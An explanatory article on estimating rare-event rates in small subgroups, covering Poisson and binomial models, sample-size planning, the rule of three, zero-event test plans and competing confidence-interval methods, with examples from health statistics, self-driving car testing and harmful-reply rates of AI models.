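# Estimating rare-event rates in small subgroups: sample size, confidence intervals and pooling over time

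## What is a rare-event rate, and why do small groups make it unstable?

A rare-event rate is the share of cases in which something uncommon happens, such as the share of babies born in a year who die in infancy, or the share of an AI model's replies that are harmful. Such a rate is easy to estimate when there are many events, as there are for most causes of death in a large country. It is harder to estimate for one county, one age group or the requests written in one language, where the count may be two, one or zero. A rate based on two events can double or fall to zero the next year even though nobody's risk has changed.

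An *event* is a single occurrence of the thing of interest, and an *opportunity* is an occasion on which it could have occurred. The *event rate* is the number of events divided by the number of opportunities. A *subgroup* is a defined part of the population whose rate somebody wants to know separately. *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Rates and Counts* (Parker, Talih and colleagues, 2023) defines rates similarly for health data, as the number of events in a population over a stated period divided by the population at risk in that period. It also notes that some of these rates can exceed 1, because one person can visit a hospital several times in a year.

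The rate depends on what counts as an opportunity for the event. Suppose an AI model gives 100,000 replies across 20,000 conversations, and 30 of the replies are harmful, all within 12 conversations. The rate is 3 in 10,000 per reply and 6 in 10,000 per conversation. Both are correct, but comparing two models makes sense only if their rates use the same unit.

### The observed rate and the underlying rate

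The observed rate is the number of events divided by the number of opportunities. It is an estimate of the underlying rate, the probability of the event at each opportunity, which is what most people who ask for a rate want to know. *Reliability of Rates*, the Pennsylvania Department of Health's guide for local agencies, calls these the "actual" and "underlying" rates, and describes the underlying rate as "free of random variation from year to year".

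The gap between the two is familiar from opinion polls, where the data are a sample, but it is less obvious when the data are complete. The National Center for Health Statistics' *Statistical reliability of estimates* notes that US death counts have no sampling error but are still subject to random variation. Kochanek, Murphy and colleagues explain in *Implementation of New Data Presentation Standards for Rates and Counts for Mortality* that the deaths that occurred are one of a large series of results that the same circumstances could have produced. For example, if each of a county's 10,000 people has a 1 in 5,000 chance of dying from some cause in a given year, the county will average two such deaths a year. But it will have none in about 14% of years and four or more in another 14%, even if the registry is flawless and the risk stays constant.

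This randomness matters when an official wants to know the underlying rate, for example to judge whether the county is a dangerous place to live or whether a new clinic has saved lives. Last year's count gives only a noisy estimate of that rate, although it is exact as a record of how many residents died that year.

### Two models of the count

To say how noisy the reading is, one needs a model of how counts arise. The simplest is the binomial model. It has *n* opportunities, the same probability *p* of an event at each, and independence, meaning that an event at one opportunity does not alter the chance at any other. The probability of exactly *d* events is then

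P(*d*) = [*n*! / (*d*! (*n* − *d*)!)] × *p*^*d* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *d*)

The average count is *np* and the variance, the usual measure of spread, is *np*(1 − *p*).

For rare events a simpler formula does nearly as well. Let *n* grow and *p* shrink while their product, μ = *np*, stays fixed. The binomial turns into the Poisson distribution:

P(*d*) = e^(−μ) × μ^*d* / *d*!

The Poisson distribution approximates the binomial when events are rare, and its variance equals its mean because the factor 1 − *p* in the binomial variance is close enough to 1 to ignore. With 1,000 opportunities and a true rate of 3 per 1,000, the chance of seeing no events is 4.96% under the binomial and 4.98% under the Poisson. The chance of seeing six or more is about 8% under both. So roughly 13% of subgroups with this size and true rate would show either no events or at least twice the true rate.

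Of the two assumptions, a common rate matters less. McGill University's *intensity rates* (2015), a set of epidemiology course notes, shows that independent Poisson counts with different averages add up to another Poisson count, whereas binomial counts with different probabilities do not add up to a binomial. In the notes' example, one trial has probability 0.1 and another has 0.7. The chance of exactly one event is 66%, but a binomial with the average probability of 0.4 would make it 48%. This discrepancy nearly disappears when all the probabilities are small, so a county that mixes people at low and very low risk can still produce a Poisson count. The resulting rate is an average over the mixture and may not describe any particular person in it.

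The independence assumption is harder to drop. According to the notes, the yearly number of plane crashes probably comes closer to a Poisson distribution than the yearly number of deaths in them, since one crash can kill many people. The 30 harmful replies may not be independent either, since they came from only 12 conversations. Counts also vary more than the Poisson model allows when the underlying rate changes with the season or the weather. One of the doubtful cases in the notes is daily deaths in France across the summers of 2002 and 2003, the second of which had a lethal heatwave.

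### The relative standard error

The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the value it estimates. Let *D* be the number of events in *n* opportunities. Under the Poisson model the variance of the count is μ. Nobody knows μ, so the observed count stands in for it, and the standard error of the count is √*D*. The rate is *D*/*n*, and if *n* is a fixed number the standard error of the rate is √*D*/*n*. Dividing this by the rate itself gives the relative standard error:

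(√*D* / *n*) ÷ (*D* / *n*) = 1 / √*D*

The number of opportunities cancels.

| Events | Rate and standard error with 10,000 opportunities | Rate and standard error with 1,000,000 opportunities | Relative standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 ± 2 per 10,000 | 4 ± 2 per million | 50% |
| 25 | 25 ± 5 per 10,000 | 25 ± 5 per million | 20% |
| 100 | 100 ± 10 per 10,000 | 100 ± 10 per million | 10% |

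The relative error of a rare-event rate, meaning its uncertainty in proportion to its size, depends mainly on the number of events observed. Four events in a million observations give a rate with about the same relative error as four events in 10,000, although the absolute error is much smaller in the larger set. Halving the relative error takes four times as many events. A subgroup with a hundredth of the population and the same underlying rate will have, on average, a hundredth of the events, and so about ten times the relative error.

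Statistical agencies use this arithmetic to decide which rates to publish. Kochanek and colleagues explain that, for data from 1989 to 2022, NCHS replaced any death rate based on fewer than 20 deaths with an asterisk. That limit corresponds to a relative standard error of about 23%, and they call it convenient and somewhat arbitrary. From the 2023 data onwards, the minimum is 10 deaths, and the confidence interval must also meet a width requirement.

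A single count of events can supply its own margin of error, unlike a single reading of a person's weight, which doesn't show how much the scale's readings vary. The McGill University notes explain why by dividing the period of observation into slices so thin that each holds either one event or none. The variance of those zeros and ones depends only on the share of ones, and adding it up over all slices gives a variance close to the total count, *D*. This relies on the Poisson model, so if events come in clusters, the true relative error is larger than 1/√*D*. The method also fails when there are no events, because the standard error √*D* is then zero, which would imply certainty that the event could never happen.

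### Confidence interval and coverage

A confidence interval turns the standard error into a range. In the Pennsylvania guide, a county with a goal of 9.0 infant deaths per 1,000 births observes a rate of 11.0, based on 50 deaths. The 95% confidence interval runs from 8.0 to 14.0. Although the observed rate is above the goal, the data are compatible with an underlying rate at the goal, slightly below it, or well above it.

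The 95% describes the method that produced the interval. If the same circumstances could repeat many times, the count, and so the interval, would vary, and 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. Kochanek and colleagues give this meaning in their account of the new standards, but they describe the older standards more loosely, saying the chances are 95 in 100 that the true rate lies between two particular numbers. The looser wording is common and usually harmless, but it applies the method's 95% to a single computed interval, such as 8.0 to 14.0, which either contains the true rate or does not.

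Coverage is the share of repetitions in which an interval contains the true value. A method designed for 95% coverage may have less, particularly when events are few, and some formulas give intervals wider than necessary.

An example in the McGill notes shows how wide a confidence interval can be. In 1989 a Canadian newspaper reported that children born near a nuclear power station on Lake Huron had 3.5 times the normal rate of leukaemia, with an interval from 0.4 to 12.6 times normal. The notes infer from those limits that there were two cases, compared with 0.57 expected at the normal rate. One case fewer would have made the ratio 1.75. At the end of the story, the newspaper gave a much more precise estimate for another station, at Pickering, where the ratio was 1.4 with an interval of 0.8 to 2.2. The same calculation gives 18 cases there.

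### Why the smallest groups fill both ends of a ranking

The leukaemia headline was based on one extreme result picked from a handful of sites. With thousands of subgroups, the same selection happens on a large scale. Wainer (2007), in *The Most Dangerous Equation*, discusses a map of kidney-cancer rates in US counties. The counties in the lowest and highest tenths both tend to have small populations. Both groups are mostly very rural and lie in the Midwest, the South and the West, often right beside each other. A reader might credit the low rates to clean air and fresh food, but could just as easily attribute the high rates to poverty, poor access to doctors, and too much alcohol and tobacco.

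In Wainer's example, a county of 100 people has one of the lowest cancer death rates if no one dies of cancer and one of the highest if one person does. In the blog post *Reproducing the kidney cancer example from BDA*, which redraws the maps from 1980s data, Ryder considers a county of 1,000 people and a typical rate of about 1 in 10,000. The expected number of deaths in that county is 0.1. Under the Poisson model, it has a 90% chance of recording no deaths, and if it records any, its rate is at least ten times the typical one. Its observed rate can never equal the typical rate because deaths are whole numbers. In a county of a million people with the same underlying rate, the expected number of deaths is 100, and the observed rate will rarely differ from the underlying rate by more than a fifth.

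The standard error of an average is the standard deviation of single observations divided by the square root of their number. Wainer calls this rule de Moivre's equation, after the mathematician who published it in 1730. It implies that a county four times as large has half the spread. (Wainer writes at one point that variation falls in proportion to sample size, but the formula with the square root is correct.) In his plot of cancer rate against population, the points form a triangle, with small counties ranging from 0 to 20 per 100,000 and the largest all near 5.

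Rural life may still affect kidney cancer, but the map is not evidence that it does. Gelman and Price (1999) showed this with a simulation in *All Maps of Parameter Estimates Are Misleading*. They took the real populations of 3,082 US counties and randomly assigned each county a true rate, regardless of its location or size. Then they drew a death count for each county from the Poisson distribution and highlighted the tenth of counties with the highest observed rates. The highlighted counties had an average population of 16,000, compared with 80,000 for all counties. Many of them were in the Mountain and Plains states, much as on a published map of the real rates.

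Their numbers also show that the top of such a ranking has little to do with true risk. The cut-off for the highest tenth was 11.2 per 100,000, about 2.4 times the average true rate of 4.65. The invented true rates varied so little that practically no county had a true rate that high, so the highlighted counties exceeded the cut-off by chance. A single death was enough to put any county with fewer than about 8,900 people above it, so a county with 8,000 people had a roughly 31% chance of landing in the top tenth.

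People have acted on one end of a ranking without looking at the other. In the 1990s, American foundations began to pay for splitting large schools into small ones, partly because small schools were over-represented among the best performers. Wainer and a colleague examined fifth-grade reading scores in 1,662 Pennsylvania schools. Of the 50 smallest schools (3% of the total), six were among the 50 best, four times the expected number, and nine were among the 50 worst. Across all the schools, size had no apparent relation to scores.

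### Chance, change and wrong classification

When counts are small, chance is the most visible source of error in a subgroup's rate, and collecting more events reduces it. Two other errors can persist however many events there are. One, which statisticians call drift, is a change in the underlying rate during the period the data cover. Adding years of data reduces chance error but gives the rate more time to change. The Pennsylvania Department of Health, for example, recommends three-year and five-year rates to collect more events, but warns that these rates may not reflect recent medical advances.

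The other persistent error is misclassification, which means recording an event that did not happen, missing one that did, or assigning one to the wrong subgroup. Kochanek and colleagues give formulas that correct death rates for misreported race and Hispanic origin on death certificates. With AI models, a judge (a person or a model) decides whether an output counts as harmful. The relative standard error does not account for the judge's mistakes, so it is 10% for 100 recorded events even if 30 of those events were recorded by mistake.

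## How many observations does it take to estimate one rare rate?

Researchers have to choose a study's size before seeing any data. They usually decide how much error is tolerable, then calculate how many observations would reduce the error to that level. Because the relative error depends mainly on the number of events, the target is a number of events, and the rate determines how many observations it takes to collect them.

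### From a margin of error to a number of events

The relative margin of error is half the width of the confidence interval divided by the estimate. With a margin of 20%, an estimate of 10 per 10,000 has an interval from 8 to 12.

Under the binomial model the count has variance *np*(1 − *p*), so the standard error of the rate is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The textbook 95% interval treats the estimate as normally distributed, meaning that it follows the bell curve, and extends *z* = 1.96 standard errors to each side. Dividing that distance by *p* gives the relative margin, *r*:

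*r* = *z* × √((1 − *p*) / (*np*))

Squaring both sides and solving for *n* gives the sample size:

*n* = (*z* / *r*)² × (1 − *p*) / *p*

The expected number of events, *np*, is therefore (*z*/*r*)² × (1 − *p*). For a rare event, 1 − *p* is practically 1, so the study needs about (1.96/*r*)² events. That is 15 events for a margin of 50%, 96 for 20% and 384 for 10%.

| True rate | Observations for a 50% margin (15 events) | For a 20% margin (96 events) | For a 10% margin (384 events) |
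|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,500 | 9,500 | 38,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 15,400 | 96,000 | 384,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 154,000 | 960,000 | 3.8 million |

RAND, an American research institute, used this kind of calculation to ask whether test drives could establish how safe self-driving cars are. Human drivers in the United States cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. According to the engineering news site GlobalSpec, RAND found that it would take 8.8 billion miles to establish a rate of that size to within 20%. The formula gives the same answer, since 96 deaths at 1.09 per 100 million miles take 8.8 billion miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 400 years to cover that distance. The human rate is much easier to measure because Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, or 8.8 billion miles in little more than a day.

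The formula is less reliable at the left of the table, where events are few. Kochanek and colleagues consider the normal approximation good from about 100 deaths, and it is still close at 96 events, where an interval computed from the Poisson distribution runs from 19% below the estimate to 22% above. At 15 events, the Poisson interval runs from 44% below to 65% above, rather than 50% either way. A planner who wants the upper end no more than 50% above the estimate needs about 23 events.

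A study designed to yield 15 events on average will yield ten or fewer about 12% of the time. The formula also requires a value for *p*, the rate the study is meant to estimate. If the true rate is half the planner's guess, the study will collect about half the planned number of events, and a planned margin of 20% becomes 28%. One way around this is to fix the number of events and collect observations until that many have occurred. The margin is then roughly what the planner wanted, but the planner can't know in advance how long the study will take.

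### What a subgroup costs

These numbers apply to each group whose rate is estimated separately. At a rate of 1 in 1,000 and a margin of 20%, a subgroup needs about 96,000 observations of its own. A group that makes up 2% of the population supplies 2% of a proportional sample, so the whole sample needs 4.8 million observations. If the rate is the same everywhere, that sample will contain about 4,800 events and give the overall rate to within 3%, far more precisely than the 20% margin requires.

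The remedy is oversampling, which means sampling the small group at a higher rate than its share of the population would give. A study could take 96,000 observations from the small group and 96,000 from everyone else. Both rates would then have a margin of about 20%, and the total of 192,000 observations would be a twenty-fifth of the proportional sample.

The full sample no longer represents the population, because the small group now makes up half of it. If the small group's rate is 3 per 1,000 and everyone else's is 1 per 1,000, the rate in the full sample is 2 per 1,000. To recover the population's rate, the analyst weights each group's rate by its share of the population: 0.02 × 3 + 0.98 × 1 = 1.04 per 1,000.

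Reweighting makes the estimate of the overall rate somewhat less precise. In this example, almost all the weight falls on half of the observations, so the 192,000 observations give only as much precision as about 100,000 drawn at random (assuming similar rates in the two groups). That smaller number is the effective sample size. Reweighting doesn't reduce the precision of the small group's own rate, because every observation within the group has the same weight.

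Survey weights often vary within each group as well, for example because some people are less likely to respond. In *Evaluation of the National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards*, Talih, Irimata and colleagues (2023) simulated how this affects the number of observations needed, using an American survey of visits to doctors. They repeatedly drew small samples of Medicare-paid visits by patients aged 15 to 24, using the survey's weights from six years. In most years, 15 to 20 sampled visits were enough to bring the full width of the confidence interval below 160% of the estimate. In 2015, when the weights were most uneven, it took more than 35.

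Oversampling works only if the researcher can tell who belongs to the group before collecting the data, and if more observations exist. A county's death register, for example, already contains every death in the county, so an agency that needs more events has to add other years or places, whose underlying rates may differ.

### When no event occurs

With a count of zero the interval above collapses to a point, but a different argument still gives an upper limit. With *n* independent trials and probability *p* of an event at each, the chance of seeing no event is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance is exactly 5%, since any higher rate would make a clean record even less likely:

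(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the limit is about 3/*n*. This is the rule of three.

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule of three (3/n) to their fellow surgeons, some of whom were claiming that their new endoscopic procedures had no deaths or even no complications. A surgeon with no deaths in 100 operations can rule out, with 95% confidence, only death rates above 3%. They took the rule from a 1983 paper by the Canadian statistician Hanley and recommended it for more than 30 patients. At 30 patients the rule gives an upper limit of 10%, close to the exact 9.5%, but at 10 patients it gives 30% when the exact limit is 26%. For other confidence levels only the numerator changes, to 2.3 for 90% and 4.6 for 99%. *Statistical design considerations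 for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends a general formula of this kind for small early trials.

*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods for judging drug safety, points out that the rule also applies within subgroups. With fewer patients, the rule gives a much weaker assurance. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a certain side effect, the limit is 1 in 1,000. If only 60 of those patients are over 80, the limit for that age group is 1 in 20. The drug may be just as safe for them, but 60 patients are too few to show it.

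A limit of 3/*n* is the highest rate reasonably compatible with the data, so using it as an estimate is misleading. The same review describes regulatory guidance under which companies use the rule to assign a frequency to side effects that emerge only after approval, and warns that this can make some of them look more common than they are. In a trial of 300 patients, for instance, a side effect that occurred once has an estimated rate of 1 in 300, while one that never occurred gets a limit of 1 in 100.

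*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* notes that the pessimism of these upper limits compounds when someone combines several of them. Suppose a surgeon looks for ten kinds of complication in 3,000 patients and finds none. Each kind has an upper limit of 1 in 1,000, so the ten limits add up to 1 in 100. But the same 3,000 patients had none of the ten complications, so the upper limit for having any of them is still 1 in 1,000. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* similarly objects to cautious upper limits because they can backfire in later predictions and decisions. It recommends using whatever else is known about the risk.

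A count of zero also depends on how carefully researchers looked for events. When a report says a treatment had no serious side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thorough the detection was, how many patients took part and how long they were followed. The rule of three uses only the number of patients.

### Test plans that allow a few events

The rule can also be used to plan a test. To show with 95% confidence that a rate is below a limit *p*, the tester runs 3/*p* trials and requires that no event occurs. A system whose true rate is exactly at the limit will pass only 5% of the time. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports RAND's calculation that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to pass such a test with the human death rate as the limit, which would take the same fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years.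 This is about a thirtieth of the distance needed to estimate the rate to within 20%, because human drivers would cause three deaths over this distance and 96 over the longer one. Passing the test shows with 95% confidence that the fleet's rate is below the human one, but not how far below.

Good systems often fail a zero-event plan. Suppose the limit is 1 in 1,000, which calls for 3,000 trials, and a system's true rate is 1 in 10,000. The expected number of events is 0.3, so the chance of seeing none is e^(−0.3), or 74%. The system will therefore fail about one test in four, even though its true rate is a tenth of the limit.

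Allowing an event or two makes the test fairer but longer. ASTM, which publishes technical standards, includes the number of failures allowed among the basic quantities in its guide to reliability tests, next to the confidence, the failure probability and the sample size. If the plan allows one event, the expected number of events at the limit, μ, has to be high enough that zero or one event would occur only 5% of the time:

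e^(−μ) × (1 + μ) = 0.05

The solution is μ = 4.74, so the test needs 4.74/*p* trials. For two events, the condition is e^(−μ) × (1 + μ + μ²/2) = 0.05, which gives 6.30/*p* trials.

| Events allowed | Trials to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 | Chance of passing if it is 1 in 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 74% | 22% |
| 1 | 4,740 | 92% | 31% |
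| 2 | 6,300 | 97% | 39% |

As the last column shows, a system with half the permitted rate will probably fail each of the three tests. To give it an 80% chance of passing, the plan would have to allow up to 12 events in about 19,400 trials. The number of trials needed therefore depends on how far below the limit the tester believes the system's rate is.

The tester has to choose how many events to allow before starting. Suppose one event occurs in the first 3,000 trials, and the tester then decides to continue to 4,740 and accept the system if no more occur. A system exactly at the limit can now pass in two ways, so its chance of passing rises from 5% to almost 8%.

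Engineers call the chance of accepting a bad system the consumer's risk and the chance of rejecting a good one the producer's risk. *Reliability Test Planning Guidance 3.0*, from DOT&E, the US defence department's office for operational testing, gives an example with one allowed failure. A classical plan with a 10% consumer's risk takes 7,780 miles and has a producer's risk of 58%, so it would reject most good vehicles. A Bayesian plan, which also uses information from before the test, keeps the consumer's risk at 10%, lowers the producer's risk to 5% and takes only 2,940 miles. But the shorter test relies on that earlier information, so it may accept a bad vehicle if the information came from easier conditions.

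Planners sometimes use the rule of three even when they expect events. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of a painkiller with 1,250 patients, a number that seemed feasible within two years. If none of them had liver problems, the rule would have put the rate below 2.4 per 1,000. But the planners expected about 16 cases, which makes the chance of seeing none about 1 in 9 million. They recognised the difficulty and added a comparison group of similar size. For self-driving cars, *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) proposes a criterion that works for any number of fatal crashes from zero to ten. It criticises earlier mileage estimates for relying on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate at such low counts.

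### Why a health agency publishes rates based on ten deaths

The National Center for Health Statistics withholds rates based on too few deaths to be reliable. It lowered its minimum from 20 deaths to 10 with the 2023 data. Talih and colleagues put the relative standard error at 22.4% for 20 deaths and 31.6% for 10. Parker and colleagues give 23% for the old minimum and 33% for the new one, but those figures fit counts of 19 and 9.

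The new standards also limit the relative width of the 95% confidence interval, which is its full width divided by the estimate, to 160%. This second condition makes no difference for a simple death rate, because ten deaths already give a relative width of 136%, with an interval from 52% below the estimate to 84% above it. The condition matters when something besides the count adds uncertainty, as with an age-adjusted rate, which is an average of the rates for each age group, weighted to match a standard population. In simulations of such rates, ten deaths gave a relative width of about 160%. Parker and colleagues explain that survey data can require as many as 30 sampled events to reach that width, which is why the standards set both a minimum count and a maximum width.

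The cutoffs of 10, 20 and 160% have no special mathematical basis. A rate based on ten deaths is hardly more reliable than one based on nine. Ten is partly a matter of convenience. Kochanek and colleagues note that it matches the minimum the agency already used to protect confidentiality in state and county data. Parker and colleagues acknowledge that standards vary with the agency, the data system, the purpose of the data and the space available for explaining how precise a number is. The agency's own health care surveys used to suppress any rate based on fewer than 30 sampled observations and flag rates with a relative standard error above 30%. The new standards also allow exceptions. In a short, focused report, an analyst can make the case for printing an unreliable rate with a footnote.

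The Washington State Department of Health tells analysts to suppress or combine some estimates based on one to nine people, but to show a zero with an interval from 0 to 3/*n*. Under the national standards, a rate based on no deaths would not appear.

Talih and colleagues, some of whom also helped write the standards, tested them on simulated and real data. The intervals for death rates kept at least 95% coverage. The intervals for survey rates mostly did too, but they fell short with only ten sampled visits and the uneven weights of 2015. The width limit is useful in such cases because it suppresses many rates that nominally have enough events. Rates whose denominator also comes from a survey needed even more data. When both samples were small, it took about 75 observations in each age group to bring the average width below 160% in all of them.

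The evaluation also found that the agency could publish more rates under the new rules. Talih and colleagues added up deaths from 1999 to 2019 in 3,147 counties and compared the old and new rules for four causes of death. For Alzheimer disease among American Indians and Alaska Natives, the number of counties with a publishable rate rose from 42 to 78, an increase of 86% (they report it as 65%). For Black Americans, 257 more counties had a publishable rate for Alzheimer disease and 187 more had one for congenital malformations. A few counties lost a rate because its interval was too wide. Most of the gain follows directly from halving the minimum count, so it isn't evidence that the new threshold is better. Whether the extra rates are useful depends on whether readers also look at the intervals.

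Because a minimum count applies to the observed number of deaths rather than the underlying rate, chance partly determines which rates are published. A county that averages ten deaths a year will reach the threshold in only 54% of years, so its rate will appear in some years and not in others. A county that averages seven will reach it in 17% of years, and the rate published in those years will be at least 43% too high, although the confidence interval will still contain the true rate in about 92% of them.

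## Which confidence interval should be used when events are few or absent?

The textbook confidence interval has poor limits when events are few and is useless when there are none. Statisticians have proposed several replacements, each with its own rule for which underlying rates are compatible with observing *D* events in *n* opportunities. For 3 events in 3,000 opportunities (an observed rate of 0.1%), the upper limit of a 95% interval ranges from 0.21% to 0.31%, depending on the method.

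### Intervals based on the normal distribution

Statisticians call the textbook interval the Wald interval. With *p̂* = *D*/*n* for the observed rate and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

*p̂* ± *z* × √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*) / *n*)

For 3 events in 3,000, the Wald interval runs from −0.013% to 0.213%. Rates can't be negative, so analysts usually cut the interval off at zero. The upper limit is a more serious problem because it is too low but looks plausible. If the true rate were 0.213%, the expected number of events would be 6.4, and the chance of seeing three or fewer would be 12%. That is far too likely to rule the rate out, since a 95% interval normally excludes a rate at either end only if data this extreme would occur less than 2.5% of the time at that rate.

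The error comes from calculating the standard error at the observed rate. When a sample happens to contain too few events, the estimate and its standard error are both too small, so the interval is too narrow and centred too low.

The Wilson interval, published in 1927, uses the standard error that each candidate rate would itself produce. It contains every rate *p* for which

|*p̂* − *p*| ≤ *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

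Take a candidate rate of 0.25%. It implies 7.5 expected events with a standard error of 2.7, so the observed three events are only 1.6 standard errors below expectation, and the interval includes the rate. The Wald method uses the standard error at the observed rate, which is 1.7 events. By that measure the gap is 2.6 standard errors, and the interval leaves the rate out. Solving the inequality for *p* gives the limits:

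[*D* + *z*²/2 ± *z* × √(*np̂*(1 − *p̂*) + *z*²/4)] / (*n* + *z*²)

In the example they are 0.034% and 0.294%. The lower limit is never negative, and with no events the interval still has a width.

The Agresti-Coull interval is a simpler approximation to Wilson's. It puts the centre of the Wilson interval, *p̃* = (*D* + *z*²/2) / (*n* + *z*²), into the Wald formula, with *n* + *z*² in place of *n*. Since *z*² is nearly 4, this is almost the same as adding two events and two non-events to the data. The added events have little effect in a sample with 50 real ones, but with only three they move the centre from 0.1% to 0.164%, and the interval runs from 0.019% to 0.308%. With no events or one, the lower limit is still negative.

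### Exact and Bayesian intervals

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses the binomial distribution itself. Its upper limit is the rate at which *D* or fewer events would occur 2.5% of the time, and its lower limit is the rate at which *D* or more would. Software finds both limits from the beta distribution:

- lower limit: the 2.5th percentile of Beta(*D*, *n* − *D* + 1)
- upper limit: the 97.5th percentile of Beta(*D* + 1, *n* − *D*)

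For 3 events in 3,000, the interval is 0.021% to 0.292%. Many authors call it "exact" because it avoids the normal approximation, but its coverage is usually above 95%.

The exact Poisson interval applies the same reasoning to a Poisson count. It is the natural choice when one person can have several events, or when the denominator is an amount of time. The limits for the expected number of events are percentiles of the gamma distribution, or equivalently half the percentiles of a chi-squared distribution:

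- lower limit: ½ × the 2.5th percentile of chi-squared with 2*D* degrees of freedom
- upper limit: ½ × the 97.5th percentile of chi-squared with 2*D* + 2 degrees of freedom

With three observed events, the limits are 0.62 and 8.77 expected events. Dividing by 3,000 gives 0.021% and 0.292% again, because the Poisson and binomial distributions are nearly the same for rare events.

An age-adjusted rate is a weighted sum of Poisson counts, which does not follow a Poisson distribution. The Fay-Feuer interval therefore uses a gamma distribution with the same mean and variance as the weighted rate. For the upper limit, it also adds one imaginary death to the age group where a single death would raise the rate most. With only one age group, the interval reduces to the exact Poisson interval.

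The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution for the rate before seeing the data, and uses the data to update it to a posterior distribution. The Jeffreys prior is Beta(½, ½), so the posterior is Beta(*D* + ½, *n* − *D* + ½). The interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the posterior, except that the lower limit is set to zero when there are no events. For 3 events in 3,000, the interval is 0.028% to 0.267%.

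Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) show in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* that the Jeffreys interval always lies inside the Clopper-Pearson interval. They also justify it without using a prior. Its upper limit is what the Clopper-Pearson formula would give for half an event fewer, and its lower limit is what the formula would give for half an event more. The Jeffreys interval is close to the "mid-P" interval, which counts only half the probability of the observed count in each tail.

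The table compares the methods on the example and gives their coverage, calculated from the Poisson distribution, at four expected numbers of events. With 3,000 opportunities, three expected events correspond to a true rate of 0.1%.

| Method | 95% interval for 3 events in 3,000 | Coverage with 0.1 expected events | With 1 | With 3 | With 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | −0.013% to 0.213% | 10% | 63% | 80% | 93% |
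| Wilson | 0.034% to 0.294% | 90% | 92% | 97% | 96% |
| Agresti-Coull | 0.019% to 0.308% | over 99% | 98% | 97% | 96% |
| Clopper-Pearson, exact Poisson | 0.021% to 0.292% | over 99% | 98% | 99% | 98% |
| Jeffreys | 0.028% to 0.267% | 90% | 98% | 92% | 94% |

### Why coverage jumps up and down

None of the methods in the table covers the true rate exactly 95% of the time, and their coverage does not move steadily towards 95% as events become more common, because counts are whole numbers. Each possible count produces one interval, and coverage at a given true rate is the total probability of the counts whose intervals contain that rate. When the true rate moves outside one of these intervals, coverage drops suddenly by the probability of the count that produced it.

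In an example from Brown and colleagues with a true rate of 0.5%, the Wald interval's coverage rises slowly to 94.5% at 591 observations, then drops to 79.2% at 592. The interval for a single event extends up to 2.96 expected events, which is the number expected in 592 observations at that rate. From that sample size on, the interval for one event lies below the true rate, and at 592 observations 15% of samples have one event. Coverage then recovers until 954 observations, where the interval for two events also falls below the true rate and coverage drops to 85.2%.

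Textbooks usually warn against using the Wald interval when fewer than 5 events are expected, or fewer than 10 in some books. Brown and colleagues looked at the warnings in 11 popular texts and found them inadequate. Even in very large samples, the interval's coverage can fall to 87.5% with five or more expected events and to 92.6% with ten or more. The condition also cannot be checked, because the expected number depends on the unknown rate. Checking the observed count instead does not guarantee coverage, because coverage is an average over all the counts that could have occurred.

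The better methods also have weaknesses. The lower Wilson limit for one event is 0.1765 expected events. If the true expected number is just below that, the interval misses it whenever the sample contains an event, so coverage is only 83.8%. Brown and colleagues suggest replacing the lower Wilson limits for the smallest counts with limits from the Poisson distribution, which are 0.051 for one event and 0.355 for two. For the Jeffreys interval, they raise the upper limit for zero events to the Clopper-Pearson value and set the lower limit for one event to zero.

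### The dispute over guaranteed coverage

The Clopper-Pearson interval always has at least 95% coverage. Because coverage jumps as the true rate changes, keeping its lowest points at or above 95% makes average coverage higher and the intervals wider. The effect is strongest when events are rare. With three expected events, a sample has no events 5% of the time, so even the interval for a count of zero must include the true rate. The interval misses only when the count is eight or more, which has a probability of 1.2%. Whenever the expected number of events is below 3.69, coverage is at least 97.5%.

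Statisticians have long disagreed about whether this is a fault. Agresti and Coull (1998), in *Approximate is better than “exact” for interval estimation of binomial proportions*, argued that exact intervals cover the true proportion too often and Wald intervals too seldom, while the coverage of Wilson's interval stays close to the stated level even in very small samples. Brown and colleagues agreed, calling the Clopper-Pearson interval "wastefully conservative". They recommended Wilson or Jeffreys for samples of up to 40 and Agresti-Coull for larger ones. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) notes that practitioners still used exact intervals widely.

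Several statisticians defended the guarantee in comments published with Brown and colleagues' paper. Casella wrote that "when you say 95% you should mean 95%". Corcoran and Mehta objected to treating too much coverage as equally bad as too little, since most people would prefer a method that is right more often than promised to one that is right less often.

Corcoran and Mehta also questioned how much longer an interval must be to guarantee 95% coverage. The Clopper-Pearson method limits the error in each tail to 2.5%, but a method can guarantee 95% coverage overall without limiting each tail this way. The Blyth-Still-Casella interval takes each candidate rate and finds a small set of counts with a combined probability of at least 95%. Its limits include every rate whose set contains the observed count. In their comparison with 25 observations, this interval was on average shorter than Wilson's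 for true rates below 10% and shorter than Agresti-Coull's for rates below 20%. Only the Jeffreys interval was shorter than the Blyth-Still-Casella interval at every rate.

In their reply, Brown and colleagues noted that the guaranteed intervals could be 8% to 10% longer than Jeffreys or Wilson intervals. Their main argument was that most statistical models only approximate reality, so "95%" already means "about 95%" in most applications, and they saw no reason to treat the binomial differently. They conceded that the binomial model holds very precisely in some settings. The guarantee matters more there than in a set of related conversations with an AI model, where the assumption of independence is doubtful.

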